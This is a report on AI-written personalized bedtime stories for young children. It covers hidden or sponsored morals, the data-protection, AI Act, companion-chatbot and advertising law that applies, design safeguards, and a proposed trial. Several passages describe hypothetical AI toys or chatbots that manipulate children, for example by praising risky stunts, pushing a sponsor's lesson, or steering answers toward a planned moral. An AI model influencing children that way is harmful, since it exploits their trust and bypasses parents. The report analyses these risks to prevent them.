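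The outcome account is also weak, for a different reason. Nobody has shown that AI stories permanently change children's values, so under this account no story app counts as indoctrinating anyone on present evidence, and a parent can't wait 10 years to find out whether one does. The method account is more practical because a parent can check tonight whether Mina feels free to disagree.

In the sponsor's case, manipulation seems a more serious concern than indoctrination, because the bank is using a character Mina likes to serve its own interests without telling her mother. Saving money is hardly a doctrine, and a few stories about it won't stop a child from considering other views.

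Manipulating young children isn't always wrong, however. Hohl gives the example of a parent who offers a toddler two sets of clothes so that she feels she has a choice and gets dressed without a tantrum. Most people would accept this trick because it is brief and the parent is acting for the child, but neither reason applies to a nightly story that serves a sponsor.

### Does it matter if the lesson is hidden?

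Meta says that StoryKit can teach values "without it feeling like a lecture". That may just mean that the stories are enjoyable. It could also mean that children absorb the lesson because they don't notice it, which is the concern in the hidden-influence account.

Old fables also teach without lecturing, but their purpose is much easier to see. Many collections of Aesop print the moral at the end. Adults who read "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to a child know what it is meant to teach, as does anyone who grew up with it. A five-year-old may not see that somebody wants to change her behavior, but the people looking after her do. An AI story about honesty can be just as open if the parent asked for that lesson and reads the text. A default or sponsored lesson can be hidden from the parent as well, which leaves nobody at home able to object to it.

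Mina's mother could therefore ask herself whether she would be willing to tell Mina why she chose the story. Suppose Mina asks, "Did you get this one because I lied about the vase?" If her mother can answer, "Yes, I wanted us to think about it," she hasn't hidden anything important. If the story works only when Mina doesn't know why it was chosen, her mother is trying to get around Mina's judgment. The company and the bank could likewise ask whether they would be willing to explain their reasons to Mina's mother.

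Telling children the lesson openly probably has little downside, since they often miss an unstated moral, as they did with *Clifford*. It also gives Mina a chance to disagree with the lesson.

One problem with personalized stories, unlike fables, is that they can show the child agreeing with the moral before she has made up her mind. Mina can listen to "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" and decide that the villagers were cruel. But in a story about herself, a girl with her name and her red glasses accepts the moral by the last page. This resembles the outward show of loyalty that Hohl tells parents not to demand, although here the show is written into the story and Mina has no say in it. Nobody appears to have tested whether children find it harder to disagree with a hero who is supposed to be them. Until someone does, parents have some reason to give the hero another name when the lesson is controversial.

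## What do current laws allow and forbid?

As of December 2026, laws restrict how companies collect children's data, how some humanlike AI characters behave toward children, and how advertisers sell to children. They restrict the lessons in a story much less. A company can use stories to teach children courage, thrift or obedience almost anywhere, unless the story is likely to cause serious harm or, in China, conflicts with official values.

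### Data about the child

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13, it must normally tell the parents and get their consent. Personal information includes names, photos and voice recordings. It also includes details such as a fear of the dark, if the company collects them from the child and links them to her name.

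COPPA covers information that companies collect *from* children, not all information *about* them. Under FTC staff guidance, it doesn't apply when parents or grandparents upload photos of children to a service for a general audience. If Mina's grandmother gives Gemini a photo of Mina and describes Mina's fear of the upstairs hallway, COPPA doesn't require Google to ask Mina's parents for permission.

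The answer can change if the app is mainly for children, because the company must then assume that whoever uploads a photo is a child. Story apps are hard to classify because the stories are for children but adults often request them. To decide whether an app is for children, the FTC considers its subject matter, features such as animated characters, and its intended and actual audience.

| What happens | Does COPPA apply? |
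|---|---|
| A grandparent uploads a photo to a general-purpose chatbot | No |
| A parent fills in a child's profile in the parents' section of a children's app | No |
| A grandparent uploads a photo to an app mainly for children, outside any parents' section | Yes |
| A child tells the narrator of a children's app her name | Yes |
| A child plays an audiobook in a children's app | Yes, if the app collects an identifier that can track her over time, though some uses don't need consent |

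The FTC amended its COPPA rules in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply, according to the law firm Davis Polk. BBB National Programs' *Reminder* explains that personal information now includes face templates and voiceprints. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* adds that companies need separate consent to disclose children's data to third parties and can't keep the data indefinitely. The FTC has said that companies need this separate consent to give the data to a third party to train AI.

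None of this protects a photo that a grandparent gives to a general-purpose app. COPPA's text covers only information from children, so only Congress can close that gap. Other laws may help in some cases. For example, the FTC can act against a company for deception if it promises not to train AI on customers' photos and then does.

Breaking COPPA's rules can cost a company up to $53,088 per violation, and states can sue too. The FTC has used COPPA against toy companies. In 2018, VTech paid $650,000 over data from its connected toys and apps, and in 2025 the FTC acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, for letting a third party collect children's locations without parental consent.

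European law has no such gap, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person the data is about, whoever supplied it. It exempts Mina's grandmother, who is using the app for purely personal purposes, but not the company. The company needs a legal reason to use Mina's photo. Consent would normally have to come from someone with parental responsibility, which a grandmother usually doesn't have. A company can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead, but it must weigh them against the child's.

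The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health and religion, so a story about a child's diagnosed phobia or baptism needs more care than one about a red spaceship. Parents can also ask the company to delete their child's data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Britain has a similar data protection law, along with a Children's Code of 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Under the code, companies should collect as little data as possible and turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. A company that makes an adaptive story app might argue that the app can't work without a profile. The code probably covers an app that Mina opens on her own to hear an audiobook, but not one that only parents use.

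### Harmful influence

Data protection law can stop a company from using Mina's photo, but not from teaching her never to question adults. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating that kind of influence. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating or deceiving people, or by exploiting their vulnerability because of age, disability or social and economic situation.

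The European Commission explains in its guidelines that the ban on exploiting vulnerability has four conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability, such as a young child's difficulty in judging what is real.
3. It aims to distort a person's behavior substantially, or has that effect.
4. The changed behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

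All four conditions must be true, and there must be a plausible causal link between them. The ban on manipulation is similar, but its second condition requires a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Suppose an app tells Mina a story in which she admits to breaking a vase. The first condition is met because the company sells the app. The second is doubtful. The story takes advantage of her trust, as any picture book does, but the guidelines count this as exploitation only if it is harmful. The third is unlikely to be met, because a minor influence isn't enough, and most children in the honesty experiments with five- and six-year-olds still lied after hearing a story in which honesty was rewarded. The fourth is not met, because admitting to breaking a vase is not a significant harm.

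A more dangerous story could meet all four conditions. One example in the guidelines is an AI toy that offers children praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. If Mina's rabbit told stories in which she climbed higher and higher shelves, and praised her each time she copied them, the company would probably be breaking the law, whether or not anyone meant to put her in danger.

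Stories that favor obedience by default are harder to judge. The guidelines say that AI systems designed to keep children dependent on them could contribute to "the shaping of their values", but they describe the resulting harm as physical and psychological. An authority would have to show more than an increase in Mina's obedience, for example that the stories made her less likely to report an adult who was hurting her.

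A company isn't automatically excused if a default arose by accident, since the ban on manipulation also covers systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data. But the guidelines generally exempt incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. They also treat open, accurate persuasion that respects people's choices as lawful. A parent who picks "honesty" and talks about it with the child is much closer to that kind of persuasion.

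Because the Act requires significant harm, it is poorly suited to preventing small changes in the values of many children. Authorities can consider how many people a system affects, but the guidelines say the effect on each individual must still be significant. An app that made millions of children slightly more cautious would probably remain legal.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the guidelines recommend interpreting the bans narrowly, but the guidelines aren't binding. No authority appears to have applied either ban to a children's story app.

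The United States has no equivalent federal law, and a law banning stories with particular morals would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, noting that fairy tales such as "Hansel and Gretel" are violent too. It is less certain that the same protection covers text written by AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

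### Attachment to a character

Laws on companion chatbots regulate the relationship between a user and an AI character. Most therefore don't cover a finished picture book, but they may cover a toy that tells stories and remembers the child.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot can fit this definition whatever its purpose, apart from some exemptions, so a company can't avoid the law just by calling Mina's rabbit a storyteller.

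One exemption covers voice-controlled speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to arouse emotion. A speaker that tells stories might not qualify, since most stories are meant to make children feel something. Still, a speaker that lets a child change one evening's plot and keeps no data about her afterward probably isn't a companion chatbot in the first place.

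New York's law on AI companions is slightly narrower than California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and start conversations, which California's doesn't mention. New York's also requires an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user. An AI storyteller that remembers a child's favorite stories but never asks how she feels might fall under California's law but not New York's.

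China's rules on AI emotional interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude educational services that don't provide such interaction.

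The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to four products. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| Product | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished picture book or audiobook | No | No | No |
| A speaker that lets a child change one evening's plot | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A toy that tells stories and remembers the child | Probably | Only if it also talks about her life and feelings | Probably, if it forms an emotional bond |
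| A toy that chats about the child's day and feelings | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Even where California's law applies, it does little about persuasion. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, take steps to prevent sexual content and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. A ten-minute story will end before a three-hour reminder appears, and the youngest children in Jayathilake and Ma's review didn't understand disclaimers. But unlike COPPA, the law lets people injured by a violation sue, for at least $1,000 per violation.

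*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that include limits on chatbot sessions. These limits could reduce how long a child talks to a character, but a short story can still contain any lesson.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. The next month, a group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. A ban on companions wouldn't necessarily cover storybook apps, because reading a book doesn't involve a conversation or a relationship.

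China's rules are much more detailed. Companies can't offer minors virtual relatives or partners, so an app that gave Mina a virtual grandfather to tell her bedtime stories would be illegal. Other humanlike services need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. They must also let parents set time limits, see a summary of the child's use and block particular characters. If Mina's mother thought the rabbit was becoming too important to Mina, she could block it without turning off the rest of the service.

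The Chinese rules also forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Content for minors must not lead them to copy unsafe behavior or develop bad habits. A company that closes a service must normally warn users in advance, but it doesn't have to keep their toys working, which families who owned Moxie robots might have wanted.

At the same time, the rules encourage companies to expand into care for children, as the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows. They also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", official values that include patriotism, harmony and honesty. China's broader regulation of generative AI also requires companies to uphold these values, and it covers finished stories even if no character talks to the child. Chinese law therefore limits a company's power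 to choose what stories teach partly by giving more of that power to the state.

The fines are small compared with Europe's. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. But authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

AI toys must also meet product safety rules. The European Union's new toy safety regulation requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health, including those from digital features, but most of it doesn't apply until August 2030. The regulation could cover Mina's rabbit, but not a story app on her mother's phone.

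### Characters that sell to children

Older American television rules also limit a character's influence. The Children's Television Act of 1990 caps commercials in programs for children aged 12 and under at 10.5 minutes per hour on weekends and 12 minutes per hour on weekdays. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces these limits, also bans "host selling", in which a program's characters sell products during the program or right before or after it.

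The ban dates from 1974 and is based on the concern that children trust familiar characters and have trouble telling a program from its commercials. Later research on food packaging and commercials supports that concern. If the rule covered AI toys, Mina's rabbit could tell her a story about courage but couldn't tell her to ask for its new accessories.

A related rule counts a whole program as a commercial if it includes an advertisement for a product linked to the program. In 2022, the FCC proposed more than $3.4 million in fines against Sinclair and other broadcasters for showing Hot Wheels toy commercials during a Hot Wheels program.

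These rules are easier to enforce than the AI Act because nobody has to prove that a child suffered harm. The FCC only has to check which character appeared, what it sold and when. Private stories would be harder to check because they aren't broadcast publicly, but a company could keep copies for a regulator.

The television rules don't cover apps, and they don't stop a company from selling toys of a character at other times. They also allow lessons that promote no product, so a cartoon character can tell children to obey adults.

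European consumer law applies to apps. It bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. It also bans companies from presenting paid promotion as ordinary media content. If a bank secretly paid for Mina's story about a talking piggy bank, the company might be breaking the second rule, but a court would have to decide whether a private story counts as media content. The rule would be easier to apply if the piggy bank had the bank's name on it.

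In the United States, the FTC can act against hidden advertising as a deceptive practice. But a lesson about saving money may not count as advertising if it mentions no brand or product, even if a bank paid for it.

### Freedom of thought and parental guidance

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is broader than any of these laws, but it binds governments, not companies. Almost every country has ratified it, though the United States has only signed it. Article 14 protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide the child in exercising that freedom, in a way that suits her developing abilities. Article 5 protects parental guidance more generally.

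The Convention therefore supports a parent who picks "honesty" for a five-year-old, but gives the child more say as she grows up. It gives companies no comparable right to guide her. It doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about how far parents may shape a child's beliefs.

In General Comment 25, published in 2021, the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child explained how the Convention applies online. The committee urged governments to ban practices that manipulate children's thoughts or beliefs, and to ban companies from targeting children with advertising based on their recorded or inferred characteristics. It also told governments to make sure automated systems aren't used to influence children's behavior or emotions.

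A reasonable reading of that last instruction is that it forbids only influence that manipulates the child or works against her interests. Taken literally, it would forbid any AI story meant to make a child kinder, which the committee probably didn't intend, since it also recognizes the value of educational technology. General comments aren't binding in the way the Convention is, but they can affect how lawmakers and courts interpret children's rights. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's preamble refers to this one.

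UNICEF, the UN agency for children, published the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. It advises governments and companies to support children's development, protect their safety and privacy, treat them fairly and explain how AI systems work. A company could use these principles to review its stories, but UNICEF can't punish one that ignores them.

### Which rules cover a story that a parent requests?

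The table applies to apps that produce a finished story from details a parent enters about the child, with no character for the child to talk to.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover the parent's story? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Data that companies collect online from children under 13 | Usually not, if the app is for adults | FTC and US states |
| GDPR | Personal data, whoever supplies it | Yes, but only the data, not the moral | National data protection authorities |
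| UK Children's Code | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | Only if children are likely to use the app themselves | UK data protection regulator |
| EU AI Act bans | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Yes, but most moral stories would be legal | National market surveillance authorities |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship | No | Injured people, through lawsuits |
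| New York's AI companion law | Chatbots that simulate an ongoing personal relationship | No | State attorney general |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Ongoing emotional interaction | No, but China's general rules on AI content do | Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments |
| US children's television rules | Commercials on broadcast and cable television | No | FCC |
| EU consumer law | Unfair or hidden selling | Yes, if the story promotes a product | National consumer authorities and courts |
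| UN Convention and General Comment 25 | Governments' duties to children | Only through national laws | A UN committee monitors governments but can't fine companies |
| UNICEF guidance | Advice to governments and companies | As advice only | Nobody |

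## How could stories and products be designed to limit their influence?

The most promising safeguard is probably for an adult to read the story with the child and invite her to disagree with it. Researchers have tested whether such conversations improve understanding, but not whether they reduce persuasion. Other safeguards would cost companies little, but the evidence for them is also mostly indirect. Current law doesn't restrict most of the lessons a story can teach, so companies and parents would usually have to adopt these measures voluntarily.

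### Leaving the child out

ELLA is a storytelling robot from Johns Hopkins University that teaches words to children aged four to six. A language model writes each story around a word the parents picked and something the child likes, such as Rapunzel or trucks (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *ELLA*). The model's instructions forbid adding the child as a character. The paper does not explain or test this rule.

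A story that doesn't include Mina as a character can't show her accepting a moral she hasn't considered, or praise her for something she never did. It is also less likely to give her a false memory, and the company needs to know less about her.

Ten children had the robot at home for eight days. On average, they rated its stories 4.2 out of 5 and learned 2.6 of their four words. The study had no comparison group, but the ratings suggest that a story can hold a young child's interest by including things she likes, even if she isn't a character in it.

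StoryMate, the reading companion that Chen and colleagues tested, personalizes the conversation about a book but not the book itself. One father said that his daughter's book was about the seaside, but the chatbot's questions somehow connected it to princesses, which she loves. Other parents can still check such a book because its text is the same for every child.

Leaving children out of their stories will disappoint some of them. One four-year-old asked ELLA for a story about a mermaid, adding "its me!" The rule could also take away the main benefit of personalized stories for children who rarely see anyone like themselves in books, though an app could give such a child an invented hero who, like her, wears hearing aids and speaks Tamil with her grandmothers. An anxious child might do better with an invented hero who shares her fear, as in many therapists' stories. A reasonable compromise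 would be to let children star in silly adventures but leave them out when the lesson is controversial or the story changes a real event.

A story can teach values without including the child as a character. The words parents chose for ELLA included "self-control", "compassion" and "justice", and a story that explains self-control needs a character who shows or lacks it.

### Showing parents the lesson

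An app could show parents the lessons it adds by default in a few lines before each story: "You chose courage. We also told the AI to write a happy ending and a hero who solves the problem alone." Some developers already publish their instructions, though other companies may object that competitors would copy theirs. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) includes the full instructions for YOLI, a board game in which children aged three to six pick tiles for a story's hero, setting and mood. The instructions require a happy ending and a cheerful tone, so a parent who read them could see that the game is a poor choice for a story about a grandfather's death.

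Instructions don't fully determine what a model writes. In the workshops by Ozturk and colleagues, students aged 10 to 18 wrote instructions for 61 chatbots. An AI grader judged that only 45 percent of the replies fit the chatbot's stated purpose and 62 percent followed its rules. These figures may be lower because the platform deliberately put errors into some replies to teach students about AI mistakes. A company would also probably write better instructions. But a model's training can add lessons that the instructions don't mention, so the app should describe the moral of the finished story as well. A second model could write the description, though it might miss an unusual moral.

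Parents also have to notice the information. In the NC State study, 13 groups of parents and children aged four to eight read stories with small labels under the pictures that said whether AI had made them. Most families didn't notice or use the labels, and several found them distracting. Parents preferred a notice on the cover, where it could help them decide whether to buy the book.

A label is even less useful to a four-year-old, who can't read it, though she may still notice that something is odd. In *Did a robot write that?*, Ratner, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested an AI storybook feature called Let's Story with 11 families in France, Britain and the United States. The title is one child's question, and the researchers also report complaints about the flat computer voice. A parent could use a question like that to start a conversation, but a better voice would remove the clue. Knowing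 that a machine wrote the story also wouldn't help the child understand what it was meant to teach her.

### Reading the story first

A parent who reads a story in advance can catch a frightening page, a dangerous stunt or an unwelcome moral. The ELLA team read every story and prepared question before the robot used them, and removed requests such as one asking a boy to show how he would do a somersault.

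Parents may not check stories thoroughly. Lack of time was the main reason families missed days with ELLA, and many families gradually moved from listening together to leaving the child alone with the robot. The parents who rely on an app most may therefore be the least likely to check its stories. An app could refuse to play the audio until an adult has opened the text, but a tired parent will just tap through it. It might work better to prepare a week of short stories at once, like ELLA's stories of about 200 words each, so that a parent can read them all on Sunday. However, those stories couldn't include events from later in the week.

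A company could also limit the number of possible stories so that a person could read them all. In Let's Story, children choose from three plots, ten settings, ten characters and three themes, and these choices have produced more than 40,000 stories in English. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person nearly two years of full-time work, which is expensive but possible.

No preview can cover a live conversation. ELLA uses a second model to catch unsafe replies, but such a filter would probably let through a remark that brave children don't ask for help.

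### Questions that invite disagreement

In "dialogic reading", an adult asks a child open questions about a story and builds on the child's answers. Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, tested it with 117 children aged three to six. Either an adult or a smart speaker read them a picture book, and half the children also answered nine questions during the reading. The questions raised scores on a comprehension test by 0.51 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between the adult and the speaker. A parent could build on the child's remarks, but the adult in the study had to follow the speaker's script and avoid doing so.

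Questions like "What did the bears break?" help a child follow the story, which could make it more persuasive, because a child can't adopt a moral she has missed. To limit a story's influence, the adult needs to ask about the moral itself, with questions such as "Was it fair to make the fox mend the kite?" or "What would you have done?" Let's Story includes discussion questions for parents at the beginning, middle and end of each story. Parents liked them, and Ratner and colleagues report that they led to richer conversations, but they are designed to build vocabulary, background knowledge and creativity. A few more questions could invite the child to disagree with the story.

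It may matter whether a parent or an AI asks the child questions during a story. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) describes a trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Those who read an e-book with an AI partner understood it better, while those who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story. A parent also knows when a story describes a family member incorrectly, and may help a child make sense of an AI that talks.

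A chatbot could also steer the conversation back to its own lesson. StoryMate asked children how the light of a sunset would affect an animal, and one girl said it would turn the animal red. Chen and colleagues considered her answer imaginative, but found that the model often took such replies literally and that its questions directed children toward the planned subject. A chatbot that treats disagreement as a wrong answer would reinforce the lesson it was supposed to help children question.

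The questions take time and can spoil the story. One girl compared using StoryMate to "taking 100 Math questions", and some parents wanted no interruptions. Early versions of ELLA asked abstract questions in the middle of the story, which confused children. Later versions asked questions at the end, first about whether the child liked the story, then about what happened in it, and then about how it related to the child's life. A question about fairness would fit well after those about the plot.

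Discussion may also help some children less than others. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested 148 children from less-resourced families in Beijing and found that the benefit for comprehension depended on the children's existing language skills.

Stories can also leave room for disagreement. The app could stop before Mina decides what to do about the fox, or retell the events from the fox's point of view. This would keep the story from showing her agreeing before she has, and counter the models' tendency to write tidy endings. But a story without an ending is a poor way to settle a child for the night, and a younger child who hears the fox's excuses may decide that stealing kites is fine. Open endings probably suit children of about six and older, and work better in the afternoon than at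 bedtime.

### Limits on repetition, memory and selling

Repetition can make a claim seem true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the more often people had seen a statement, the truer it seemed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* notes that researchers have found this effect in people aged 5 to 80. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* cites evidence that it extends to opinions and moral judgments. The effect may be weaker in stories, because a story's moral rarely appears in the same words twice.

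An app could count how often each lesson appears in its recent stories and limit the repetition. If three heroes in a row were rewarded for obeying, the next hero could be right to disobey. The limit should apply only to new stories, because young children enjoy and learn from hearing an old story again, as a parent in the ELLA study pointed out.

ELLA also tells at most four stories a day. After the fourth, it tells the child that it is "dreaming up" new ones. A limit can hurt a child's feelings when it comes from a character they like. After a speech recognition error stopped ELLA from telling one boy another story, he concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me". It may be kinder for a parent to explain the limit.

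Limits on memory could make it harder for a company to use a child's confidences to influence her. Chen and colleagues warn against collecting more data about children, but also suggest keeping lasting profiles of each child's progress and preferences. As a compromise, an app could keep a record of her interests and reading level, delete what she said about her fears and quarrels after each story, and show her parents what remains. But then the app couldn't help her face a fear gradually over a week unless her parents entered it again each night. In experiments with adults, personal details have added little to AI's persuasiveness, so this safeguard may protect a child's privacy more than her independence.

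A ban on selling would be simpler. No brand could appear in a story, no sponsor could pay for a theme, and no character could ask for a purchase. Ownership would still matter without advertisements. Let's Story, for example, is part of an app by the game company Gameloft and Ferrero, which makes Nutella and Kinder chocolate, and families used it for more than 2.4 million story sessions in about six months. Its stories could make a child fond of a chocolate company's app without mentioning chocolate. But sponsors can also pay for things that families value, such as this app's 19 languages, and more apps would have to charge without sponsors. At a minimum, a sponsored app could name its owner before the first story.

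### Marking what the story made up

When a story changes a real event, the child may later remember the invented version. In the "Mr. Science" experiment, asking whether an event really happened helped older children much more than three- and four-year-olds, so a spoken reminder may work for a six-year-old but not for a three-year-old.

An app that rewrites a real event could end the story with a short page for the parent to read aloud: "What really happened: Mina stood at the bottom of the frame and went home with Grandpa. What we made up: Mina climbed to the top." The page should be part of the book, because Mina may find it years later, when nobody remembers what happened. For children under five, it is safer not to rewrite a real event at all. Mina could instead hear about an invented girl who climbs a castle wall, though her mother might feel that this defeats the purpose of the story.

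### Checking the defaults from outside

An outside auditor could look for morals that recur across many families' stories, a pattern no single parent can see. The auditor would send the app thousands of invented requests that vary the child's gender, country and chosen lesson, then count who gets rescued, who gets punished and who asks for help. This requires no real child's data. Generating the stories would be cheap, but paying people to read a good sample of them would cost much more.

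Automatic checks alone can miss a story's moral. In YOLI, a second model scores each story and suggests improvements, and the scores rose over repeated drafts. But the scoring guide covers the hero, setting, mood, object, activity and surprise guest that the story was supposed to include, so a story could get full marks while teaching children never to question an adult.

Auditors would also have to repeat the check whenever the company changed its model or instructions. If they graded companies pass or fail, companies might make their stories even blander to be safe. Publishing the patterns and letting parents judge them would avoid that and leave the choice of values to families.

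### A feasible trial

A single trial could test both personalization and a package of safeguards. Researchers could recruit 800 families with children aged five to seven and randomly assign 160 families to each of five groups. Children this age are old enough to answer questions but may still be easy to persuade.

| Hero | How the child hears the stories |
|---|---|
| The child | The app reads them aloud |
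| An invented child | The app reads them aloud |
| The child | A parent reads them, with safeguards |
| An invented child | A parent reads them, with safeguards |
| No AI stories | A parent reads ordinary picture books on other subjects |

The safeguards would be a note about the story's lesson, two questions that invite disagreement, and a page explaining which parts of the story are invented. If they worked, later trials could test which of the three mattered.

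The families would hear four stories a week for six months, or about 100 in all. Every AI story would teach children to ask for help when they are stuck, a mild lesson that parents would approve in advance. All four AI groups would hear the same plots, so researchers could read every story beforehand. The trial would therefore not test stories that adapt to the child.

Staff who didn't know the children's groups would test them before the stories began, when they ended and six months later:

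- **Values:** Does the child ask for help with a puzzle that is too hard? Does she think better of a character who asks for help or of one who struggles on alone?
- **Identity:** How does she describe herself? Does she believe that harmless events from the stories happened to her?
- **Persuadability:** After a new story whose hero prefers one of two unfamiliar games, which does she choose? Can she say what the story wanted her to think, and give a reason to disagree?

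If a fifth of the families dropped out, the trial would still have a good chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.25 between the groups with different heroes, or between those with and without safeguards. It would probably miss a difference of 0.1.

In a trial, parents would see every story, and children could refuse any of them. The stories would contain no sponsored content, frightening events or bad behavior by real people. An independent committee could stop the trial if children became distressed. At the end, researchers would tell the children which events were invented and delete the children's personal details. These limits would prevent researchers from testing the most worrying lessons, such as never questioning an adult, so those lessons might have lasting effects even if the milder ones tested did not.
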